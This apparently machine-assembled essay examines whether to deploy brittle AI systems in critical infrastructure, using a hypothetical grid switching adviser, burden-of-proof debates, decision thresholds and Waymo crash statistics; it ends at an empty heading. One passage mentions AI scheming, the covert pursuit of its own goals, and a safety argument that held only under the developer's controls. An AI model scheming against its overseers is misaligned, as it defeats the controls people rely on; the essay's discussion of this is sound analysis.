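# Deploying brittle AI systems in critical infrastructure: safety cases and deployment gates

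## Critical infrastructure, brittle AI and the decision to deploy

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems, such as energy, water, transport and communications, whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy or security. Operators run these systems with operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and signals. Much of this technology follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, but a growing part relies on artificial intelligence. Each operator has to decide when an AI system is good enough to deploy.

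The decision to deploy is hard because AI systems can be brittle, meaning they tend to perform well in familiar conditions and fail abruptly outside them. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, and the data it receives in use may differ from the data its developers trained and tested it on. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. For a model that learned to schedule pumps during ten wet years, the first drought is a distribution shift. The model may still work well, but it will usually produce a schedule whether or not it does, and a bad schedule can look just like a good one.

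An organisation might use deployment gates and safety cases to decide whether to deploy a brittle AI system. A deployment gate is a decision point that a system may pass only if it meets criteria set beforehand. For example, a water company might let a leak-detection model start closing valves only after a year-long trial in which it missed no more than two leaks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The safety case for the leak-detection model would include the trial results and an account of what happens to the town's water if the model closes the wrong valve.

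### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers often picture an industrial plant as a stack of layers, with the machinery at the bottom and the office at the top. The usual version, the Purdue Model, numbers the layers from 0 to 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the clearest official account of where AI is used, or could be used, in those layers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries.

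| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training predictive models or for spotting large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | Lightweight pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control software and operators' screens for one process | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
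| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that oversee a whole site, and databases of past readings | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computing | Language models and AI agents for workflow; analysis of plant data, including threat detection |

Predictive models, which estimate a number or a category from past data, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data the company has exported from the plant. According to a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, infrastructure operators have used prediction and anomaly detection for many years, and have only recently added generative AI and agents that can act on a user's request.

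The table can be read as a rough ranking of danger. A faulty model inside a local controller can affect a machine with nobody in between, whereas a language model that garbles a maintenance summary has produced a bad document. Advice complicates the ranking because an operator who trusts a level 3 recommendation will move equipment that the system doesn't move itself. CISA and its partners include such advice by defining AI to cover systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. They use "safety" only for physical safety, such as when software controls a dam or directs traffic, and "security" for protection against intruders.

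### How far adoption has gone

The boldest description of adoption is in *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper published on 3 December by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It argues that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and that adoption is happening faster than the ability to guard against the risks is growing. The paper describes this as a repeat of the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created a cybersecurity problem they still struggle with.

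Survey figures suggest a more cautious industry. *AI for the Grid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70 percent of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning and 54 percent for grid development, but only 23 percent for daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred to keep software in an advisory role. CSIS judged that AI tools in the electricity sector were still at the pilot stage. These figures are older than the Carnegie paper, which matters because the field is changing quickly. Still, the two accounts are compatible if AI is now routine in planning offices but still uncommon in control rooms, and most of the evidence from 2026 fits that reading.

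Some of that evidence comes from New York. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, ordered electric, gas and water companies to file an inventory of all their uses of AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reproduces the commission's list of concerns, which includes hallucinations, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". It also reports that the companies use AI to model outages and electricity use. Con Edison, which serves New York City, uses it for customer service, for inspections and mapping, and to find equipment problems before they affect anyone. The New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone footage for managing vegetation, and National Grid uses it to look for spare capacity so that large new customers can connect.

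None of the uses on that list involves switching power lines, but the list covers only uses that companies and regulators chose to mention in public. The commission ordered a complete inventory, so it presumably did not have one. Utilities must also state whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first filings are due within 60 days, with further reports twice a year, and they should give a much better count than any survey so far.

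The US Department of Energy is paying for tools that would bring AI closer to operations, mainly through the Genesis Mission. The mission joins the department's 17 national laboratories with partners in industry, universities and nonprofits, according to ASU (2026), the Arizona university that won one of its grants. Much of the grid work concerns planning. POWER Magazine reported in February that the department aims to make decisions on connecting new projects to the grid up to 100 times faster. Brookhaven Lab leads a three-year, $14 million project to build a foundation model of the grid, a large model that users can adapt to many tasks. It hopes to simulate a billion scenarios for new electricity demand in 24 hours. Executive Gov lists Con Edison and National Grid among the partners, so companies now filing inventories in New York are also helping to build these tools.

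Other projects are meant for the control room itself. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) describes a proposed national AI platform that would support grid operators in real time and keep evolving while in use. The laboratory says operators now rely on firsthand experience and limited data. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi) presents eGridGPT, a generative model for the electric grid, and a tool that applies an AI model to control-room alarms. The Energy Department funds the alarm tool, which runs on the operator's own premises. Both projects blur the division in CISA's map, which places generative models mostly in the office.

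### Why a grid is unlike ordinary software

Withdrawing a faulty AI tool is much harder on a power grid than on a shopping website. A company that runs a website can release a new feature, watch the error reports and remove it within hours, and most of the software industry's habits developed around being able to do this. Grid operators have to keep supply and demand in balance at every moment, and they cannot take the system offline to investigate an odd result. If they switch off an AI tool, something else has to do its job immediately.

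Failures also spread, because when one power line drops out, its load moves to the remaining lines, and one of those may then fail. CSIS notes that this kind of instability can lead to cascading failures and widespread blackouts. A blackout then affects water pumps, phone networks and traffic signals, which all need electricity. Nobody has a complete picture of these links, and Energy Department officials are using AI to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). Pendleton and colleagues observe that data centres need power, water and telecommunications, so AI depends on the same services that are coming to rely on it.

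When AI causes harm in critical infrastructure, the harm is physical. Pendleton and colleagues contrast a model that fails at a bank, where a customer may get an unneeded fraud alert, with an AI-enabled control system that fails at a utility, where "the power might go out and pipes run dry". The bank can apologise and reverse the alert, but there is no equivalent remedy for a hospital that lost power or a family that spent three days of extreme heat without cooling.

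A high average success rate can hide failures on the days that matter most. A model that gives sound advice on 364 days of the year and dangerous advice on one has a daily success rate of 99.7 percent, which would be excellent for most software. If the bad day is the day of the worst storm in a generation, the rate is almost useless for judging the model's value to a grid. Operators most need help in emergencies, where past data are scarcest. Emergencies are also becoming more common. CSIS reports that service interruptions on the US grid have increased over the past decade, particularly because of extreme events.

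### An adviser in the control room

In a hypothetical example, a regional grid company has bought an AI system that recommends line switching to its control-room operators. Opening or closing a breaker changes the paths that electricity can take, so switching the right one can relieve an overloaded line without cutting anyone off. The system learned from ten years of the company's records. Operators decide whether to follow each recommendation and do any switching themselves. In ordinary summers the system has done well, often finding options that the operators had missed.

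Now the forecast shows a heatwave hotter than anything in the ten years of records, and two of the four equal lines that feed the main city are already out of service. (These figures are invented too, and real power flows are more complicated.) On a typical summer peak the city draws 1,200 megawatts, so with all four lines working, each carries 300, and each can safely carry 650. With two lines out, the other two carry 600 each, which is close to the limit but still within it. In the heatwave, air conditioning pushes demand up to 1,300 megawatts. Hot, still air also cools the wires less, so the safe limit on each line drops to 580. Together the two lines can carry 1,160 megawatts, which is 140 less than the city needs.

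The adviser recommends closing a breaker to bring those 140 megawatts in through a neighbouring district. On every hot afternoon in its records, that route had at least 200 megawatts to spare. This afternoon the neighbouring district is as hot as the city, and the route has only 80 to spare. If the operator follows the advice, the route overloads and its protective equipment disconnects it. The two city lines must then carry 650 megawatts each again, above their limit of 580. If one of them also disconnects, the last line must carry 1,300 megawatts, more than twice its limit, and the city loses power.

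The recommendation looked the same on the screen as hundreds of good ones before it. A conventional power-flow calculation using that afternoon's temperatures could have exposed the error if somebody had run it in time. Still, the company was not necessarily wrong to deploy the adviser. Without any new route, the operators would have had to cut off 140 megawatts of demand, perhaps tens of thousands of homes, during dangerous heat. A better adviser might have proposed cutting 60 megawatts and sending 80 through the neighbouring district, and might have done so faster than a tired operator with two lines down, but nobody in the control room knew before the heatwave which kind of adviser they had.

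### Four views and the questions between them

People who agree on the facts of this story can still disagree about what the company should have done beforehand. Some think it should have presumed the adviser hazardous until the developer produced positive evidence of safety. Others reply that refusing a useful tool can also harm people, and that the company should weigh the harm from waiting as well as the risk of error. Advocates of safety cases would have asked for a written argument that this adviser was safe to use on this grid, within stated limits on heat and on lines out of service. Others would have deployed the adviser in stages, giving it little authority at first and more as its record grew, which somewhat resembles the oversight and failsafe measures in CISA's guidance. These views can overlap. For example, a company could require a new safety case before each stage.

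When they disagree, it is usually over one of four questions. How do AI systems fail when conditions change, and is there any warning? How much can testing prove about a failure so rare that ten years of records contain no example of it? If the adviser makes a mistake, will a gradual rollout or a fallback to manual operation catch it in the minutes before the lines disconnect? And who should decide whether to use the adviser in the control room: the company that sells it, the utility that wants it, or a regulator acting for the people who would lose power?

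## The view that a new AI system is hazardous until shown safe

The grid company could have assumed that its switching adviser was dangerous and kept it out of the control room until the developer showed that it was safe enough. Several summers without a known problem would not have been sufficient evidence, since they would show only that nobody had yet caught the adviser giving dangerous advice.

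Most people who defend this presumption were writing about systems much more capable than those used in critical infrastructure, and often about human extinction, which affects how much of their reasoning applies to a utility. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a reply to researchers who doubt that AI is dangerous, Yampolskiy (2021) argued that developers bear the burden of proof, both when they deploy a system and for as long as it runs. In *Taking control*, a policy paper that first appeared in 2023 with Akash Wasil as co-author, Miotti (2025) proposed "gating critical experiments", which would require a company to satisfy government inspectors before it built or released a powerful model. Miotti objected to responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies voluntarily promise to add safeguards once tests reveal dangerous abilities, arguing that they treat AI as safe until an auditor proves otherwise.

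Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) developed the idea most fully in *Affirmative safety*. Affirmative safety means that a developer must give positive evidence of safety, not just a lack of evidence of danger. In their scheme, a regulator lists the kinds of harm that matter and sets an acceptable probability for each, and the developer must show that its activities stay below these limits. One illustrative limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI leads to a major security risk through cyberattacks. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that AI developers now choose the risk categories, set the thresholds and judge their own safeguards, so the company whose conduct is in question also decides which risks society should tolerate.

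A milder version of this view, which does not depend on the risk of extinction, appears in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024). In it, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote that those who put AI systems into the world should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed. A utility could already write this requirement into a purchase contract.

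### Proof, evidence and precaution

"Shown safe" is ambiguous, and people who agree on the phrase can want very different things from a developer.

Yampolskiy initially asks developers to prove that a system is safe whatever its abilities, whatever it later learns, and wherever and however long customers use it. Yampolskiy concedes that this is a very high standard, comparing it to showing that a pit bull is safe to everyone, and hopes for at most some non-zero probability of safe behaviour. That would be no use to a grid company, because an adviser that gives safe advice once in a thousand tries would also qualify.

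Wasil and colleagues ask for strong evidence of three kinds: behavioural (what the model does), cognitive (how it works inside) and developmental (how the developer built and trained it). For the switching adviser, behavioural evidence might be its recommendations in thousands of simulated heatwaves. Cognitive evidence might show that its recommendations depend on the temperature in the neighbouring district, and not just on the route usually having room in the afternoon. Developmental evidence would include a list of the conditions missing from its ten years of records. The developer would also have to describe its security, safety culture and emergency plans. Cognitive evidence is the least mature of the three. Wasil and colleagues admitted in 2024 that research on the inner workings of AI models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen an argument that a system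 is safe.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) ask whether international law obliges states to regulate AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strongest reading of the principle goes further and reverses the burden of proof, so a state should keep a potentially harmful product off the market until its seller proves it safe. Druzin and colleagues favour this reading for AI but concede that it lacks sufficient international support. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof.

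On a weaker reading, uncertainty justifies a restriction but does not require one. World Trade Organization rulings, for instance, allow a government acting in good faith to base a health measure on the views of a respected minority of scientists. An energy regulator that reasoned the same way could forbid the use of the adviser during heatwaves because a few competent engineers distrusted it, but could also allow its use.

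AI companies have already done something like this voluntarily. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both switched on stronger safeguards for new models in 2025 without definitive evidence that the models had dangerous abilities. Anthropic did so because it couldn't rule them out. Both companies still released the models with these safeguards, whereas a company that presumed its model hazardous would have withheld it.

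### Why the developer should carry the burden

One argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they may know the most about the risks their systems pose. In 1995, when New Zealand tried to reopen a case against French nuclear testing, Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice argued in dissent that this burden should fall on the party threatening the damage, since that party may hold most of the information about it. Druzin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI developers. Wasil had made a practical version of the point in an April 2023 post, *Shifting the burden of proof*, arguing that outside auditors will probably have less money, expertise and access to the newest models than the developers they check.

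This argument is only partly right for a grid. The developer knows the adviser's training data, but the utility knows its own lines, weather and operators' habits. Neither can show alone that the adviser is safe in that control room. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes how this split can leave a customer without a usable safety argument. Google DeepMind had argued that scheming by its AI, meaning covert pursuit of the AI's own goals, could not cause severe harm, but the argument covered only use inside Google, with Google's controls in place. A customer gets the model without those controls and has to make a new argument. So it seems more sensible to divide the burden, making the developer responsible for the model and the utility responsible for how it uses the model.

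The developer, who holds the information about a system's safety, may also have a reason to distort it. Yampolskiy gives the example of tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. For this reason, Wasil's post calls for a government body, or one the government approves, to review the developer's evidence.

Another argument is that when harm is irreversible, a regulator that waits for conclusive evidence of danger may get it only from the disaster itself. Small island states argued this way in the climate negotiations of the early 1990s. Druzin and colleagues quote Vanuatu's ambassador: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." A blackout is less final than a drowned island or human extinction, because power comes back and engineers can correct the adviser. But deaths from heat during a blackout are permanent, so the argument keeps some force for a grid. It doesn't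 justify spending any amount of money to avoid any amount of risk, as it might for extinction.

Wasil's post objects to assuming that a model is safe whenever evaluators fail to find a danger. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, which broke up in 1986 after a seal failed. Earlier flights had returned with damaged seals, but the damage had not led to catastrophe. Feynman argued that this was "no guarantee that it will not the next time", because nobody understood why the seals were eroding.

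The switching adviser's good record has the same weakness. It is evidence about how the adviser will perform in an unprecedented heatwave only if somebody knows that it would reason the same way there. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking this by asking the developer to predict what the system will do in new situations, then testing the prediction. If the developer had predicted the adviser's response to 1,300 megawatts of demand with two lines out, and then simulated that case, the simulation might have revealed the error months before the heatwave.

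A compulsory test presumes that a system is hazardous only if an inconclusive result keeps the system out. If a model may be deployed unless the tests find something wrong, the burden of proof is still on the tester. This distinction applies to the mandatory national rules that OpenAI requested from Congress in September 2026, which include evaluation gates before deployment, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

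### How far medicines, aircraft and reactors resemble AI

Defenders of the presumption often add that it is not radical. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, called for a similar approval system for AI (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*).

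Medicine is the closest match in one respect. Regulators can approve a drug that does well in trials without knowing exactly how it works, and nobody knows exactly how most machine-learning models work either. But drug trials are informative because they enrol hundreds or thousands of patients who resemble the people who will later take the drug. The grid company has only one grid on which to try the adviser, and that grid may see an extreme heatwave once in ten years. Cost is another difficulty. Hinton put the price of satisfying the FDA at about a billion dollars, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). A drug company may recover that from millions of patients, but a firm with a few dozen grid operators as customers probably couldn't.

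Aircraft makers also need a regulator's approval before they sell a new design. They can bend a wing on the ground further than any expected flight would bend it, then use well-tested physics to work out what the result means in the air. There is no comparable theory for predicting an AI model's behavior in untested cases from its test results, and a model that does well at 40 degrees may do badly at 41. Choosing to compare AI to drugs or to aircraft also tends to imply an opinion about delay, since critics often accuse the FDA of holding back good treatments, while few people complain that safety standards for airliners are too high.

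Nuclear reactors have the most explicit numerical safety requirements. Wasil and colleagues report that a US reactor design must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also wants the risk of death from reactor accidents to stay below 0.1 percent of certain other risks that Americans face. No reactor has run for 10,000 years, so engineers estimate how often each part fails and combine the estimates. For example, if a cooling pump fails once in 100 attempts to start it, and an independent backup does the same, both will fail about once in 10,000 attempts. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts this way, because it consists of thousands to billions of numbers, none of which has a failure rate they could look up.

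The analogies are more accurate as a description of how industrial suppliers behave. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that suppliers in other safety-critical markets ship their components with a safety justification. For example, a component built to IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, comes with a safety manual. AI models generally come without a safety justification. A utility that demanded a safety manual for its AI switching adviser would be asking the developer for something its other suppliers already provide.

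The grid adviser also fits these precedents better than the most advanced models do in one respect. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that powerful AI differs from an ordinary product because staff could misuse it, or thieves could steal it, before its release. For such models, a gate at deployment comes too late. A switching adviser can't overload a line until somebody acts on its advice, so a gate before it enters the control room is in about the right place.

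### When waiting is the better bet

A simple calculation, with illustrative figures, can help determine how much doubt about the adviser's safety should prevent its deployment. Suppose the company can either deploy the adviser now or study it for a year before deciding. Let *p* be the chance that the adviser is unsafe. If the company deploys an unsafe adviser, it loses *L*. If it waits and the adviser is safe, it loses a year of benefits, worth *B*. If it waits and the adviser is unsafe, the company learns this from the study and loses nothing.

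The average cost of deploying now is *p* × *L*, and the average cost of waiting is (1 − *p*) × *B*. Waiting is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *B* / (*L* + *B*).

Suppose a long blackout would cost the city $5 billion and a year without the adviser would cost $40 million. Waiting is then the better choice if the chance of a serious flaw is above 40 / 5,040, or about 0.8 percent. If engineers put that chance at 2 percent, deploying now costs $100 million on average and waiting costs about $39 million. The company should wait, even though the adviser is 98 percent likely to be fine.

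This gives the presumption a precise meaning without demanding certainty. The developer has to bring the chance of a serious flaw below about 1 in 125. That chance would have to reach zero only if waiting had no downside or the possible loss were infinite, and some writers on extinction treat the loss as close to infinite. Wasil's 2023 post weighs the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity against the benefit of having safe AI a few years or decades earlier. With stakes that high, almost any doubt justifies waiting. A utility doesn't face those stakes, so it can't rely on the same argument.

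The result depends heavily on the assumption that waiting reveals whether the adviser is safe. If a year of study would expose an unsafe adviser only with probability *r*, the threshold becomes *B* / (*rL* + *B*).

| Assumption | Chance of a flaw above which waiting is better |
|---|---|
| *L* is $5 billion, *B* is $40 million, and waiting always reveals a flaw | 0.8% |
| Waiting reveals a flaw half the time | 1.6% |
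| Waiting reveals a flaw one time in ten | 7.4% |
| Waiting costs $400 million and always reveals a flaw | 7.4% |
| A flaw would cost only $50 million, and waiting always reveals it | 44% |

The low threshold also depends on the assumption that an unsafe adviser is certain to cause the blackout. It might do no harm until a heatwave arrives with two lines already out. If there is only a one-in-ten chance of that happening before the company finds the flaw some other way, the average loss from an unsafe adviser drops to $500 million and the threshold rises to 7.4 percent. If the company also spends its year of waiting just watching the adviser in normal weather, and so has only a one-in-ten chance of exposing the flaw, the threshold rises to 44 percent. Waiting therefore helps little unless the company uses the time to test the adviser under conditions likely to expose the flaw, such as simulated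 heatwaves.

Nobody knows *p* either, but the company only needs to know whether it is above or below the threshold. Engineers who can't say whether the chance of a flaw is 2 percent or 20 percent can still decide if the threshold is 0.8 percent, but not if it is 7.4 percent. Druzin and colleagues address this kind of ignorance by citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle who nevertheless accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. One city's blackout may not count as such a catastrophe. The calculation also leaves out a third choice, a limited trial, which might let the company learn about the adviser with much less than $5 billion at stake.

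### Whether the rule amounts to a ban

One reader of Wasil's 2023 post raised an objection that has recurred ever since. The reader argued that nobody knows what a proof of safety for an AI system would look like, so requiring one would amount to a ban on AI development. If officials didn't enforce the rule literally, the reader expected a result in some ways worse than a ban, either thousands of pages of paperwork that only large companies could produce or a proof of some narrow property with little connection to safety.

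Miotti, who defends this view, says that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. Wasil, another defender, admits in a post that researchers could not say concretely what evidence would be enough. Companies also struggle to show safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded AI companies' published safety policies and found that one company accepted the need to prove safeguards effective before deployment but offered no proof that its own were sufficient. The company scored 10 percent on that item.

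Against the demand for proof the objection seems to me decisive.

This argument has much less force against a demand for strong evidence, especially when the system has a narrow job. A pit bull in a fenced yard only has to be safe around the people who come through the gate, not around everyone, everywhere, like the one in Yampolskiy's example. The switching adviser works on one grid with a known set of breakers, and engineers can check each recommendation against the physics of power flow. Bringing the chance of a serious flaw below 1 percent under stated conditions is hard, but it is a familiar kind of engineering task, unlike showing that a general-purpose chatbot will never help anyone do harm.

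The other common answer is to set stricter standards for more dangerous systems. Miotti would leave most AI development alone, require affirmative evidence of safety above a certain amount of computing power, and prohibit training beyond 10^24 arithmetic operations outside a single international institution. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would require extensive guarantees of safety and controllability for the most capable and dangerous systems, and proportionate oversight for weaker or more specialised ones. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would sort models into hazard levels like those that American agencies use for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens.

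These scales answer the objection that the view amounts to a ban, but they mostly measure the power of the model, which is a poor guide to danger on a grid. An adviser that learned from ten years of one company's records would probably need so little computing power that it would escape scrutiny altogether under Miotti's tiers, while a huge language model that summarises maintenance reports might need a regulator's permission. For infrastructure, it makes more sense to scale the standard to what the system can do to equipment and how many people depend on that equipment. The threshold calculation supports this, because a company can tolerate far more doubt when a mistake would cost $50 million than when it would cost $5 billion.

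Even Hinton, who wants approval before release, doesn't want a ban. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), reports that he thinks AI development will not stop and that people should not refuse the technology because of its risks.

Still, a rule that permits most uses of the adviser can rule it out when it matters most. Suppose the developer convinces the company that the adviser is safe in ordinary summers with all four lines working, but not in worse conditions. The company then has to switch it off on the afternoon when the city is 140 megawatts short. Whether that protects anyone depends on how well tired operators cope without it.

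## The view that waiting has costs of its own

Without the adviser, the operators will probably cut off 140 megawatts of demand in the heatwave, whereas a good adviser might show them how to cut only 60. People who stress the harm of waiting therefore compare the adviser with the operators who would do the job without it. An adviser that sometimes errs may still be an improvement, because operators also make mistakes and their ordinary software also fails. In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power in a blackout that involved no AI. A software fault had silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, and the operators failed to notice that their lines were dropping out.

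The comparison can be made roughly precise for the afternoon of the heatwave. Let *q* be the chance that the adviser's recommendation is the bad one, which blacks out the whole city and its 1,300 megawatts of demand. Following the adviser then cuts off less power on average than ignoring it when

1,300*q* + 60(1 − *q*) < 140,

which means when *q* is below about 6.5 percent. A blackout is worse per megawatt than a planned cut, because operators can plan around hospitals and share the cut between districts. If each megawatt lost in a blackout counts five times as much, the limit falls to about 1.2 percent. Even then, a company that refused an adviser with a half-percent chance of error would do more harm on average than one that used it.

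### What the grid's AI builders promise

The US Energy Department and its laboratories mainly argue that people cannot examine enough of the grid's possible futures without AI. Hendrik Hamann, chief AI scientist for innovation, science and security at Brookhaven, told the department's Genesis Mission summit in July 2026 that plausible grid conditions can number in the billions, while planners analyse only a few. Stony Brook University's *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit* quotes him as saying, "Without AI, we plan and operate the grid scenario-poor."

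Conventional software solves the power-flow equations from scratch for every scenario. Hamann's grid foundation model learns from many grids and operating conditions how demand, generation and network layout determine the flows, then estimates the answer for a new case directly. Dario Gil, who directs the mission, gave an example in POWER Magazine's *The Genesis Mission*. A study of the Texas transmission grid, with 2,000 nodes and 4,000 possible equipment failures and other contingencies, would need about 10 billion power-flow calculations. Conventional methods would take 20 years, and Gil's colleagues expect the new model to take two months. At that speed, a planner could test every pair of line outages at every plausible temperature, and might discover long before anyone needs the route through the neighbouring district that it has only 80 megawatts to spare.

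Other Genesis tools are for decisions under time pressure. Marcelo Elizondo, a technical lead on the planned national platform for grid operators, told PNNL that operators can have as little as three hours to make important decisions in running electricity markets. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes an assistant in which language models coordinate several specialised agents, including one that schedules generation and another that simulates a hurricane and looks for equipment that might fail. To try to prevent hallucinations, the system takes its numbers from established engineering software and verifies them before an operator sees them. In tests on standard grid models, it consistently produced correct results. Kibaek Kim, one of its developers, says it empowers operators rather than replacing them.

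Grid operators sound interested, if more guarded. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) reports that Le Xie, a board member of the grid operator PJM, urged the industry to adopt "responsible optimism". The software firm OATI says its AI cut the time California's grid operator spends processing outages from six hours a day to 30 minutes, with people still making all critical decisions. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports savings of $20 million from better scheduling of power plants and up to $100,000 an hour from better forecasts.

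These benefits are real, but they support a narrower conclusion than "deploy now". Much of the promised speed is in planning, where engineers have time to check an answer before anyone builds or switches anything, so a strict rule for control rooms need not delay it. The fast models may also be least reliable where planners need them most. Choi, who builds such tools, lists extreme cases missing from the training data among the hurdles to using AI in grid operation. Choi's colleagues still validate their fast models with detailed simulations and human review, according to *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid*, a page from the National Laboratory of the Rockies that uses the federal government's new name for AI. The measured savings are in hours and dollars. There appears to be no published count of outages that AI advice has prevented, which would be the most useful evidence for judging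 whether delay is dangerous.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis have much better data. Waymo, a sister company of Google, analysed 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The cars were in about 180 injury crashes, 82 percent fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected for human drivers over the same distance. They were in 95 percent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

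Waymo's researchers had to estimate the human crash rate from police records and total mileage in the areas where the company's cars operate. They included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is a crash for each of them. Since about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, they raised the human rate to compensate. They then gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts usually have more crashes per mile. For Waymo, they counted crashes that the company must report to the federal road safety regulator and in which anyone was allegedly injured, whoever was at fault. The correction for unreported crashes is probably the easiest step to dispute, but without it the reduction would still be around three-quarters.

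Waymo has an interest in the result, so an outside check is valuable. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and includes only crashes that a typical person would report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. The institute still relied on mileage data that Waymo provides voluntarily and its competitors don't provide. Its president, David Harkey, said the present data system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring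 of a large-scale expansion.

If these figures are even roughly right, waiting means that people are injured in crashes that could have been prevented. When its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. A year's pause at that scale would have meant about 45 more such crashes. Waymo also cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which modelled the choice between releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers and waiting years for much safer ones. In the model, early release prevented more harm. But the study assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers, and the grid company doesn't yet know whether its adviser is safer than its operators.

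### What an average leaves out

Waymo's human benchmark includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, so the 82 percent does not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on traffic as it is, which includes drunk drivers. That benchmark seems right for deciding whether a city is better off with the taxis, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the taxis are as safe as they ought to be.

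Other omissions matter more for infrastructure. The comparison covers too few miles to give a separate result on deaths, and it doesn't cover snow or freeways. In 2026, several Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also pointed out that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The total combines many versions of the software, so it is a better measure of past cars than of the next update. It also counts only crashes, which leaves out incidents such as one in March 2026, when a Waymo car reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

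An average also doesn't show whether failures happen separately or together. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of stalling on a given day. If they stall independently, the city gets about one stalled car a day and a tow truck removes it. If they share a software fault that stalls them all on the same day, the city gets no stalled cars for years and then 1,000 in one afternoon. The average is the same in both cases. Engineers call the second case, in which many units fail at once from a shared cause, a common-mode failure. Human drivers rarely fail this way because no single update changes how all of them drive.

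A grid can have fewer outages on average and still suffer more harm. Suppose operators working alone cause ten small outages a year, each of which leaves 5,000 homes without power for an hour, for a total of 50,000 home-hours. With the adviser they cause only two, but once in 20 years, on average, the adviser also causes a blackout that leaves 400,000 homes without power for ten hours. The number of outages falls by almost 80 percent, but the average yearly harm rises to 210,000 home-hours, more than four times what it was. The chance of getting through five years without the big blackout is about 77 percent, so a five-year trial would most likely show only the improvement.

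Someone who favours early deployment can reply that the comparison should count home-hours instead of outages and include the big blackout. They can add that the operators' side should include its own rare disasters, such as the 2003 blackout. Both points are correct, and they make comparison with the existing system the right standard in principle. Utilities have decades of records of how often human-run grids collapse, but the adviser's record is too short to supply its one-in-20-years figure. Until someone can estimate that figure, the company can make a fair comparison for ordinary summers but can do little more than guess for the heatwave.

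### Faults that appear only in use

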